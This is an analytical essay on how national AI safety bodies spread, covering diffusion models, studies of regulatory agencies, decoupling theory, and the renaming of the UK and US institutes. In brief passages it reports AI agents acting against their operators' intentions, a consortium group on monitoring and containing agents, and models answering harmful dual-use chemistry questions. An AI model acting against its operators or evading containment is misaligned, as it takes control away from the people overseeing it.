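An invented country has a yearly hazard of 4 per cent when none of its peers has a body, so its odds are 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042. If *r* is ln 4 (about 1.39) and half of the country's peers have adopted, the model adds ½ · ln 4 = ln 2 to the logarithm of the odds. This doubles the odds to 0.083 and raises the hazard to 0.083 / 1.083, or 7.7 per cent. If all the peers have adopted, the odds are four times as high as at the start and the hazard is 14.3 per cent. Over five years, the country has an 18 per cent chance of adopting if its yearly hazard is 4 per cent, and a 33 per cent chance if it is 7.7 per cent.

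The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a peer. If a researcher treats all other countries as each country's peers, *s* is the same in any one year for every government that has not yet adopted. The model then cannot separate *r* · *s* from *a*(*t*), because both change every country's odds equally from year to year. To estimate *r*, the researcher needs peers that differ between countries, such as trading partners or countries with the same language.

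### Ten adoptions, or six

The table gives the yearly hazard for the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. It uses the broad count and dates each body first by when it opened or took on the role, then by when the government announced it.

| Year | Without a body at the start | Created one | Hazard | No announcement at the start | Announced one | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
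| 2023, from November | 28 | 1 | 4% | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 5 | 19% | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| 2025 | 22 | 3 | 14% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 2026 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 18 | 0 | 0% |

The evidence for diffusion among the ten countries depends on which dates are used. By date of creation, the hazard peaked in 2024 and then fell while the number of adopters kept growing, which is the opposite of what one would expect if each new body had encouraged the next. By date of announcement, the hazard rose with the number of adopters until 2025, which looks much more like diffusion.

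The definition of adoption also affects the model through *s*, which includes peers' adoptions. At the end of 2025, seven of the other nine countries at Bletchley's smaller session had a body on the broad count, and five did on the strict count. With *r* at ln 4, the model would multiply Australia's odds by 2.9 on the broad count and by 2.2 on the strict count.

Ten adoptions are also very few. A model with a baseline for each of the four years and one variable for each of the five explanations has nine numbers to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per estimate, so ten adoptions could support only one.

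Even a single comparison gives an imprecise answer. Of the ten countries at the smaller session, eight now have a body, odds of 8 to 2. Of the other 18 signatories, two have one, odds of 2 to 16. The first odds are 32 times the second, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 4 to about 270. Attendance and adoption therefore went together, but how strongly is uncertain.

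The strict count creates a worse problem, which statisticians call separation. All six countries on it are high-income democracies that belong to the OECD, attended the smaller session, and are either the United States or its allies. Since no country without these traits has adopted, the model keeps fitting better as *b* grows, and the estimate has no upper limit. Some methods give a finite estimate by assuming in advance that very large effects are unlikely, but with only six adoptions, that assumption would determine much of the result.

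### Traits that come as a package

Of the nine countries that founded the Network, eight are high-income and seven belong to the OECD. High income, membership of an international organisation and ties to other governments therefore occur in nearly the same countries. A researcher who finds that rich countries adopted safety bodies more often will also find that OECD members and Network members did.

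The table gives correlations across the 28 signatories to show how severe the overlap is. For two yes-or-no traits, the correlation is 1 if every country has both or neither, and 0 if the traits are unrelated.

| Traits | Correlation | Countries with only one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of the Global Partnership on AI; smaller Bletchley session | 0.93 | India |
| High income; OECD member | 0.71 | Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye, UAE |
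| United States or an ally; smaller Bletchley session | 0.65 | Netherlands, Philippines, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye |
| High income; smaller Bletchley session | 0.56 | Chile, Ireland, Israel, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, UAE |

The first row is the most troubling. Founding the Global Partnership and attending the smaller session are reasonable measures of, respectively, closeness to international organisations and direct ties between governments. Among these countries, the two measures differ only for India, which helped to found the Partnership but did not attend the session. Founding the Partnership predicts adoption slightly better on the broad count, which includes India as an adopter, while attending the session predicts it slightly better on the strict count, which does not. The choice between two of the five explanations would then depend on whether India's institute,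 which had not been formally constituted by October 2026, counts as a national AI safety body.

This overlap, which statisticians call collinearity, makes an estimate much less certain but does not bias it. In an ordinary linear regression with two variables, a correlation of 0.93 between them makes the standard errors of their estimated effects about 2.7 times as large as if they were uncorrelated.

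More data do not always solve the problem. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, studied 77 cases in which a West European government created an independent regulatory agency, nearly eight times the number of national AI safety bodies. He measured the share of existing agencies in three ways: across all sectors, among sectors with the same type of regulation, and within a narrower group of similar sectors. Each measure predicted new agencies when he used it alone. But the correlations between them were 0.85 to 0.95, and when he put all three into one model, they were statistically significant only as a group, not individually. He could tell that the spread of agencies elsewhere mattered, but not which agencies governments had been watching.

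### Keen governments and uneven shocks

Studying more countries would not remove the selection problem, because governments choose which networks to join and networks choose their members. Suppose that ten governments are keen on testing AI and each have a 30 per cent chance of creating a safety body in a given year, while ten others are indifferent and each have a 2 per cent chance. Nine of the keen governments and one of the indifferent ones join a network that has no effect. On average, 27 per cent of members will create a body in the first year, compared with 5 per cent of non-members. A researcher who could not observe keenness would conclude that membership made governments more than five times as likely to create one.

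The model uses the previous year's peers, so the supposed influence comes before the adoption. This doesn't account for a government's own interest in AI safety, which may predate both. The obvious remedy is to measure that interest before the first summit, for example from ministers' speeches or research grants in 2021 and 2022. If membership still predicted adoption among governments that had been equally interested then, selection would be a less convincing explanation. But a government can also become interested in private, which old speeches wouldn't show.

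Shared shocks cause a similar problem. The baseline *a*(*t*) allows for an event that affects every government equally, but ChatGPT probably alarmed governments more in countries with many AI engineers. Those countries also tend to be one another's peers. They would adopt at about the same time even if they ignored each other, which would inflate the estimate of *r*. Gilardi called this pattern "spurious diffusion". A researcher could let the effect of having many engineers vary from year to year, but each extra year adds another number to estimate from the same ten adoptions.

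### What the spread of regulatory agencies can teach

Gilardi's study is the best example of weighing domestic causes, international rules and imitation in a single model. It covered seven areas of regulation, from telecommunications to food safety, in 17 countries between about 1950 and 2002. He treated each country's decision in each area as a separate case, and had 117 cases and 4,405 yearly observations in total.

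All three kinds of cause seemed to matter. The table shows some of the hazards his model predicted, with the other variables held constant within each pair or group.

| Change in conditions | Predicted hazard |
|---|---|
| Utilities not privatised, then privatised | 0.04, then 0.14 |
| No EU telecoms directive of 1997, then the directive in force | 0.03, then 0.42 |
| Agencies in 10, 50 and 90 per cent of similar cases | 0.03, 0.11 and 0.33 |

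Gilardi estimated that the hazard would roughly quadruple if the share of similar cases with an independent agency rose from none to half. In the invented example above, the same rise only doubled the odds. He interpreted the effect as emulation, since governments seemed to treat an independent agency as the normal way to regulate, whatever it achieved. He avoided calling it learning. His measure gave every existing agency equal weight, while a government that was learning would pay more attention to some agencies' results than to others'.

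The evidence for emulation is weaker than the evidence that agencies spread between countries in some way. Gilardi's model allowed the chance of a new agency to change smoothly over time, but it had no separate baseline for each year. If some trend of the 1990s made all the governments more likely to create agencies, part of its effect could be mistaken for the influence of existing agencies. Competition between countries could also produce the same results.

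The effect of EU law does not carry over to AI safety bodies. The directive required countries that still owned much of their telephone company to separate ownership from regulation, and most of them did. No international organisation has imposed a comparable duty on governments to test advanced AI. Two other EU directives in the model had no clear effect on their own, so a weak recommendation from the OECD or the UN might do little.

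Gilardi's domestic causes do not easily explain AI safety bodies either. He argued that governments created agencies partly to assure investors that rules would not change after an election, and partly to stop their opponents from undoing a policy. Most AI safety bodies make no binding rules, so they can offer neither benefit. Gilardi could also check whether agencies followed privatisation, because countries privatised their utilities in different years. Nobody studying AI safety bodies can make a similar comparison, because powerful chatbots arrived almost everywhere at once.

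Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín (2011), in *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, extended this kind of study to 48 countries and 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007. They separated four channels through which an agency might spread. For example, a government deciding whether to create an electricity regulator could follow:

- electricity regulators in other countries
- regulators for other sectors in its own country
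- agencies in other countries generally
- agencies in other sectors generally

Atanasov (2013) explained their method in a Bulgarian review, *Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света през последните четири десетилетия*. They used a logistic regression with a separate hazard for each year, much like the model above. They tried several kinds of closeness to decide which foreign countries mattered most, including a common language, the share of one country's exports that went to the other, and joint membership of the EU or the OECD. They also controlled for income per head, the size of the country and the number of political actors who could block a policy change.

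They had many adoptions to study. According to Atanasov, governments created fewer than five agencies a year until the 1980s and more than 15 a year from the 1990s to 2002. By the end of 2007, about 73 per cent of the 720 combinations of country and sector had an agency, which makes roughly 525 adoptions. Governments merged and renamed many agencies but almost never closed one completely.

Jordana and colleagues concluded that earlier theories had overemphasised the national side of diffusion and ignored its stages. An earlier version of the study, *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (2009), reached the same conclusion using data from 16 sectors, going back to the 1920s. Levi-Faur and Jordana had also studied 12 sectors in 19 Latin American countries and found that agencies in the same sector abroad mattered at least as much as agencies in other sectors at home.

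Gilardi's finding about political obstacles held up less well. He found that opening a utility market to competition led to an agency mainly where few political actors could block policy changes, because investors elsewhere already trusted the rules to last. According to Atanasov, the wider study contradicted the idea that such obstacles substitute for an agency. A domestic cause can look convincing in one region and fail in a larger sample, and no sample of AI safety bodies is nearly as large as Gilardi's.

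The importance of sectors probably carries over in a general way. It suggests that people who work on the same subject in different countries can influence each other more than colleagues in the same government do. This would fit both the epistemic community explanation and the one based on ties between testing institutes, so it can't help distinguish them.

It is harder to apply the stages into which Jordana and colleagues divided diffusion: a slow start, a rapid take-off and a final period when few countries are left to adopt. They expected influence to come mainly from the same sector and the same country early on, and more widely later. With ten national adopters among more than 190 states, AI safety bodies could still be at the slow start, or their spread could be nearly over within a small group of rich and friendly states and never begin elsewhere. Both would look the same in 2026.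 The study's sample also left out most of Asia and Africa, so it offers little guidance on whether Kenya or Indonesia will follow.

### What national AI strategies can teach

Far more governments have written an AI strategy than have set up a safety body, so strategies offer a larger sample. But researchers have so far mostly compared the contents of these strategies, without modelling why governments wrote them.

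In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu looked for signs of influence by comparing the wording of documents from 53 countries, the EU and six UN or UN-linked organisations. Their program searched for topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Because the result depends on the program's settings, they ran thousands of versions and merged similar topics until they had 18. They reasoned that if international organisations had shaped national plans, those plans should share topics with the organisations' own documents.

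Singh and colleagues saw little sign that international organisations had influenced national AI policies. The EU was the main exception, since its documents shared a topic with those of most member states, and it had asked its members in 2019 to draft AI policies. The World Bank's documents shared a topic with those of several developing countries, including India, Egypt and Uganda, and one of UNESCO's topics also appeared in the French strategy.

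This is only modest evidence against the explanation that international organisations drove the spread, because a health agency and a technology ministry will use different words even if one persuaded the other to act. Similar wording can also arise without influence. The topic that the EU shared with its members also appeared in the strategies of Australia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Uganda, so it may partly reflect the ordinary language of government programmes. Spain shared another topic with much of Latin America, and their common language may explain some of the overlap.

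Their results also show that similar strategies have little to do with similar institutions. The United States, China and Canada each had a topic that was almost absent from the other strategies, while Japan and South Korea shared one. Yet all five countries now have an AI safety body. Governments with very different strategies can still borrow the same institution, and comparing the strategies would not have predicted which ones would.

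In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) recorded the goals, methods and principles in the texts of 74 national strategies and three regional ones. Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the national strategies and ethical use in 68, but human rights were a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. Faveri and Bhasin saw the widespread themes as a sign of strong convergence, which they thought had sped up since 2020.

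Agreement on research is poor evidence of influence, because almost any government would support research in its AI strategy, whether or not it had read another country's. The claim about speed is also doubtful. Faveri and Bhasin counted how many strategies mentioned each theme in each year, but the number of strategies varied widely between years, with 18 from 2019 and nine from 2020. A theme that appeared in every strategy would therefore have seemed to lose half its support in a year. They acknowledged that the counts could mislead, but thought percentages would be no better because there were so few strategies per year.

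Their regional comparison is more useful. African national strategies matched their regional strategy most closely. EU members followed theirs on economic aims and regulation but less on diversity and inclusion, and the Nordic and Baltic countries varied. Faveri and Bhasin suggested that African governments with few AI specialists had used the African Union's strategy as a template. This is plausible, but only for national strategies written after the African Union's, which dates from 2024. They also wrote that the causes of convergence remained underexplored. The African result might also apply to what a future safety body is designed to do in a country with few specialists. It is weaker evidence about whether the government would pay for one, since no African Union member has a safety body yet.

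Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared the strategies of 25 countries at different income levels. She found that governments faced similar problems but had devised different solutions. A minority wanted to lead on technical standards, while most deferred to existing international ones. A government that defers might be content to use tests designed by British or American institutes, which would be a reason not to build its own institute. Radu's study was descriptive and did not test this.

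Even the number of countries with a national AI strategy depends on how a strategy is defined. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 by the end of 2025, counting only documents that dealt solely with AI and covered the whole country. Radu counted more than 80 by the middle of that year, and Singh and colleagues more than 60. Researchers also disagree about who went first. Singh and colleagues named the United States and Canada in 2016, whereas Faveri and Bhasin named Canada in 2017. In a model of diffusion, whether Canada was a leader or had an American example to follow depends on which account is used.

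### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Since the sample can't grow quickly, the best evidence will come from pairs of countries that differ in as few of the causes as possible. Australia and New Zealand are the most promising pair. Both are rich democracies in the OECD and the Five Eyes, both helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, and neither has a frontier developer. Australia took part in the smaller session at Bletchley and joined the Network. New Zealand did neither, and it has no safety body. This contrast favours peer networks over wealth, regime type and the Partnership as the explanation. New Zealand has only about a fifth of Australia's population, but Singapore is about as small as New Zealand and has set up a safety body. A researcher would still need to find out whether New Zealand's officials ever proposed an institute and, if so, why ministers turned it down.

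France, Germany and Italy make a good second comparison because all five explanations fit them almost equally well. They are rich democracies in the EU, NATO and the G7, and all three attended the smaller session. Only France has clearly created a national body. It also hosted an AI summit and already had two state institutes evaluating AI together. Future summit hosts could help separate these two possible causes. If hosts without such institutes also set up safety bodies, the summit would be the better explanation.

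Hosts usually volunteer, however, so it would help to look at a role that governments don't choose. The G7 presidency passes between members in a fixed order, so a country's turn doesn't depend on its interest in AI safety. Japan announced its institute in the last month of its 2023 presidency, which fits the idea that international attention speeds up decisions. But Italy held the presidency in 2024 without creating a body, and Canada and France created theirs before their turns in 2025 and 2026. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that the presidency by itself has a strong effect.

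A larger study could follow Jordana and colleagues in treating AI safety bodies as one of several "sectors", perhaps alongside national AI strategies, cybersecurity centres and data protection authorities. If a country adopted all of these early, its wealth or administrative habits would be a likely cause. If it was early only with an AI safety body, the researcher could look for a cause specific to AI, such as contact with the British institute or with worried scientists. Governments have created enough of the other institutions to estimate the effects of income and regime type fairly well, so researchers would have fewer effects to estimate from the small number of AI safety bodies.

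The clearest answer would come from a lottery. Suppose the UN or the British institute offered to train testers and lend software, and 40 governments without a safety body applied for 20 places. If the organisers drew names at random, winners and losers should on average be equally rich, keen and democratic. Suppose five years later eight winners and two losers had a safety body. If the help had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the winners' favour only about three times in a hundred. Organisers who expected more applicants than places could run a lottery at almost no extra cost, but they could not choose the countries they most wanted to help.

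## Whether countries copy the function or only the name

Assigning AI safety bodies to governments by lottery would still mislead researchers if the eight winners each opened an office, gave it a website and never tested a model. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does. If decoupling is common among AI safety bodies, then much of what has spread is the name, and a study of adoption mostly explains which governments wanted that name.

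### Why a government might want only the title

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt structures because outsiders think them proper, whether or not they help with the work. These structures bring trust and money. If a structure doesn't suit the daily work, managers keep the work separate from it and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference.

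Meyer and three colleagues applied this idea to states in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They imagined that somebody had discovered an unknown society on an island, and predicted that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries and a seat at the United Nations. They also expected a good deal of decoupling, because some parts of a foreign model are easier to copy than others. For example, a government can found an education ministry in a week, but training teachers takes years.

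*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations alike. An organisation may give in to others it depends on, hire professionals trained in the same methods, or, when it doesn't know what works, copy an organisation that looks successful. Copying out of uncertainty should be common among AI safety bodies, since the early followers had few results to judge the British institute by.

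On this world-society view, countries with very different needs should create bodies with similar titles and mission statements, but the work those bodies do should differ far more. The Congo's 1963 research council, in a country with nine research scientists, fits this prediction.

The opposing view is that a body with little capacity is a first stage. Its director can ask for more money, and its foreign colleagues expect answers. After an accident, ministers will probably give new work to an existing office. The name can also create pressure, because a member of parliament may ask what the safety institute has tested. Britain fits this view well, since its institute's technical staff roughly tripled in two years.

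The two views differ most in what they imply about later years. If governments wanted the name to present at a summit, the gap between name and function should remain long afterwards, but if a body that does little is at a first stage, it should do more as it gets older.

### Signs of function in five bodies

Four signs would show that a body does the work its title promises:

- Technical staff: it directs people who can run and interpret a test of an advanced model.
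- Published evaluations: it issues reports that name a model, explain the method and give the results.
- Tests before release: it examines models that the public cannot yet use.
- Influence on a decision: a developer, minister or buyer acts differently because of a result.

| Body | Technical staff | Published evaluations | Tests before release | Influence on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over 100 | Yes | Yes, with an interruption in 2026 | A minister has quoted its measurements |
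| US | About a dozen staff in 2024 | Yes, until mid-2026 | Yes | NIST mentions product improvements, without examples |
| Singapore | Some; number unclear | Yes, mostly joint tests | None known | None known |
| India | At partner institutions | None known | None known | None known |
| China | None of its own in June 2025 | None known | None known | None known |

Influence is the hardest sign to find, even in Britain. A minister may quote the institute's figures on cyber tasks without having changed a decision because of them. The best evidence may be in confidential letters to developers, so an outsider could easily underrate the larger bodies' influence.

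The American body shows that function does not depend much on size. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies can join its tests, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can really do. But NIST did not list the evaluations, and they may have varied greatly in depth.

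Singapore looks like the closest example of a body that started with little capacity and grew, since it was helping to lead the Network's joint tests within six months of its designation. But the Digital Trust Centre already existed, so it may have had some of this ability before the designation.

India's institute has done little of its own so far, but its slow start could still be a first stage. China's association is closer to what Meyer would expect because it has no testers of its own, although several of its member institutions do test models.

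The 24-country assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also fits the world-society view, since countries did much better on institutions than on technical safety and evaluation. The older of the five bodies do more, as the first-stage view predicts. But the two oldest also belong to rich countries with close ties to the main developers, which may explain their record better than their age does.

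### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

An institute can also change its name and continue its work. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Kyle called the British institute's new name "the logical next step". Kore and Dhawan reported that the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech.

They also listed changes to the institute's public material. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and mentions of AI causing unequal outcomes or harming individual welfare disappeared. The institute had named public accountability as a criterion for its evaluations, but now wrote about keeping the public safe and secure instead. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected that the new scope explicitly excluded bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed.

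The change removed a stated commitment, because bias was among the harms the institute had planned to test for when it was founded. It is less clear how much testing stopped. Kyle thought the new name described the institute's work better, which suggests that bias had been a small part of it. If he was right, the change reduced decoupling, since the institute stopped promising work it hardly did. Before either country renamed its institute, critics had complained that the focus on safety pushed other harms aside, as Iyer noted in *From Safety to Innovation* (2024).

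The institute works on more than weapons and crime, despite its narrower name. In a September 2026 statement, Narayan used its measurements to discuss AI agents that had acted against their operators' intentions, behaviour that ministers in 2023 would have called a safety problem.

### The American institute changes its name twice

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). This is an odd reason to change the institute, which had never had the power to limit anyone. Lutnick added that CAISI would evaluate and enhance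 American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

Kyle had named subjects that his institute would not work on, but Lutnick mostly rejected a purpose that his institute did not have. It is therefore hard to find a testing task that the US institute lost. CAISI carried on testing, published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. People had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

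Lutnick also gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation new work by making it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. NIST wrote that the centre's agreements with developers would help officials understand the international competition in AI. Comparing Chinese models with American ones serves both that purpose and security.

The second change, to CAISSI, had even less to do with testing. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the new term covers the existing legal definition of AI, and laws stay as they are unless Congress amends them. Someone who judged the body by its name alone would think its subject had changed.

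### The consortium's new name and its old silence

NIST also runs a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on how to measure AI. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and grew to about 280 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, saying the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and the use of American technology. FedScoop pointed out that NIST had never published records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. The consortium may have worked in private, but it left no public evidence that it carried out its function under the "safety" name.

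The renamed group has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security that NIST restarted from the old consortium. Another, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, aims to help intelligence analysts use language models. Its listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, poor reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The word "bias" has outlasted "safety" in the United States, but this group's subjects do not include unfair treatment of people, which makes it a small example of decoupling.

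The consortium's work became easier to see after the word "safety" was dropped from its name. By October it had been renamed again, as the NIST SI Consortium. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the consortium's Task Group 8, on the monitoring and containment of agents, had commented on guidance about incidents during training and testing. No such group was among the six announced in May.

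### Washington returns to testing before release

Fifteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, his staff were discussing a government role in vetting models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributed this to models that could find security flaws very quickly and precisely. Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of safety concerns, was the first to cause panic.

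CAISI announced its three later testing agreements on 5 May 2026, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps:

1. Treasury, intelligence and cybersecurity officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber-attacks.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.
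3. If the model does count, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that critics called the promised oversight performative and said it would change little about how and when companies released models.

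The order fits poorly with the view that a thin institution is a first stage and will gain authority as it grows. When testing became urgent, Trump gave the main powers to the NSA. He gave NIST's director only an advisory role and did not mention CAISI. The United States has taken up the function again, but its AI safety body did not gain the expected authority.

At almost the same time, the public lost access to the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it had not released the text. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based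 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The essay proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already hold defence contracts, have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers.

The American government appears to have kept testing while showing less of it. Meyer's decoupling theory fits this case poorly, because it describes organisations that display a structure and hide how little happens behind it. When the subject is secret, published evaluations are therefore an unreliable sign of whether a body performs its function, but without them outsiders cannot distinguish careful secret testing from very little testing.

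The American body still publishes some work, though it seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models. It helped to write the October guidance on incidents, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An Associated Press story of November 2026, carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, was therefore too broad in saying that the body had stopped publishing its research.

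Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, has filled a little of that gap. It developed a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI and tried it on about 30 models. Each of the test's 600 questions could serve a good or a harmful purpose. The best models answered about 67 per cent correctly, and models usually answered even when they identified the possible harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

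### Did a narrower mandate protect the institutions?

Defenders of the new mandates can argue that a body with fewer opponents is more likely to survive. A government that dislikes talk of bias or existential risk may still pay people to find out whether a model can attack a power station. Britain's experience supports this argument. The institute kept almost all of its budget under the new name, and the Treasury later promised it more. The new name did not hurt the institute's funding, though Labour might have paid for it under the old name too.

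In the United States, the narrower mandate won CAISI the support of at least one Republican senator, Ted Budd, who asked the White House in June 2026 to let it publish again. His letter, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for finding security flaws in DeepSeek's. A Republican would have found it harder to defend an institute known mainly for studying bias.

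But this protection was limited. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI lost a director after four days in April and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director has stood in since. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this might bring prominence and money to the centre, whose budget had not grown. Others feared officials would alter or soften its findings to please the industry.

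Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security issue sidelined consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also wanted officials to explain their decisions publicly. The American change is more serious for accountability than the British one, because Britain deleted a phrase about accountability from its institute's material, while American officials withheld the test results that anyone would need to judge their decisions.

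### Retreat, adaptation or a second round of diffusion

The British and American institutes both kept testing after losing the word "safety" from their names, and the American one signed agreements with three more developers, so what happened to the testing is best described as adaptation. Britain's decision to leave bias out and the American government's decision to keep results for particular models private can fairly be called retreats.

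In a second round of diffusion, governments would copy a new kind of institution from each other, perhaps a security body that tests AI models for cyber-attack and weapons risks. The name changes are weak evidence that this has begun. Britain, the United States and then the Network all dropped "safety" in 2025, but Canada, Japan, South Korea and India kept the word, and Australia chose it for a new institute after Britain and the United States had dropped it. The United States' return to pre-release testing is also weak evidence of copying, because Mythos and similar models would have alarmed American officials whatever Britain did.

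The best candidate for a second round is inside the United States. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a state programme to test AI models, saying that the stakes were too high to take companies at their word. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes it as the first state-run programme of its kind in the country and presents it as a response to weak federal oversight. More than 80 scientists will contribute through a centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from a $500 million partnership between the state and private backers. The programme is meant to do much of what a safety institute does, though it doesn't use that name. However, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it will not test models before their release.

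## How the concentration of expertise in a few firms affects the spread

Most national AI safety bodies can test a model only once its developer has released it, which is much the same limit that New York's programme faces. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, decide who sees a new model before its release. Governments without early access may see no point in an AI safety body, open one that has little to do, or leave the hardest tests to Britain and the United States. But the same companies have often encouraged governments to test AI, so their dominance could also have helped these bodies to spread.

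### What testers need and who has it

To test the strongest AI systems properly, a government needs four things that frontier developers largely control or can outbid it for:

- Unreleased models, preferably with more than an ordinary user's access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers this deeper access in 2025, when they worked together on the companies' safeguards, according to Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.
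- Computing power. Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest, and they or their governments could make it unusable.
- Experienced researchers, whom AI companies can pay far more than any civil service.
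- Knowledge of how developers train their models. The British institute's researchers do not receive this. Without it, they can't check whether a developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, or whether a model had already seen their test questions.

The pay gap is the easiest of these to measure. The New York Times article of May 2026 in The Indian Express put the British institute's top salary at £145,000 a year (about $195,000), excluding senior leaders. Many of its staff had given up packages worth several million dollars at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's top salary, and five such packages would use up the American body's yearly budget.

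Some people join anyway. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a job in San Francisco and leads its team that simulates attacks. Some of his colleagues called their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

People also move from government to the companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that examined the appointment noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting such a company. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, became the institute's chair and then sold his stake. These cases suggest that the pool of experts is small, but they provide little evidence of how quickly ordinary staff leave.

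Governments have some expertise of their own. The British institute has hired weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers, and it works with the intelligence agencies. An AI company would struggle to assemble the same team, so developers benefit from the institute's expertise when they give it access to a model.

### Does a lack of access put governments off?

The concentration of expertise in a few companies could slow the spread of AI safety bodies by weakening the case for funding them. Suppose a technology minister asks the finance minister to fund thirty testers. If no developer will share a model before release, they could test only products already on sale, which Britain may have tested too, so the finance minister might well refuse.

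The best evidence for this is that many governments praised public testing at Bletchley or Seoul and then set up no safety body. Adoption has also slowed sharply since February 2025, with Australia the only newcomer. But no government is known to have given lack of access as its reason, and the slowdown began more than a year before the US government started to restrict foreign access to American models. Most governments that did set up a body also had no known promise of access to models before release. They may have thought that tests on publicly available models were worth paying for, especially in languages that American developers neglect.

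Dependence on a few companies could also slow adoption by diverting money. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, argued that restrictions on American models would push other countries towards building their own. It mentioned Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in South-East Asia and a British coalition, including the arms company BAE Systems, that planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A government that spends its AI budget on such a project has less left for testers, although it will also have a model of its own that should be tested.

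### Does it leave the bodies with little to do?

A government may set up an AI safety body and then find that developers won't work with it. The staff can still attend meetings, write guidance and test public models, but they can't test models before release, which is the work that made the British institute famous. Only the British and American bodies are known to have done this, which is the best evidence that the companies' control over access limits what safety bodies in other countries can do.

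Even in Britain, outsiders can't tell how complete the testing is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The institute also keeps much of its research private. A developer could therefore refuse access for months without Parliament finding out.

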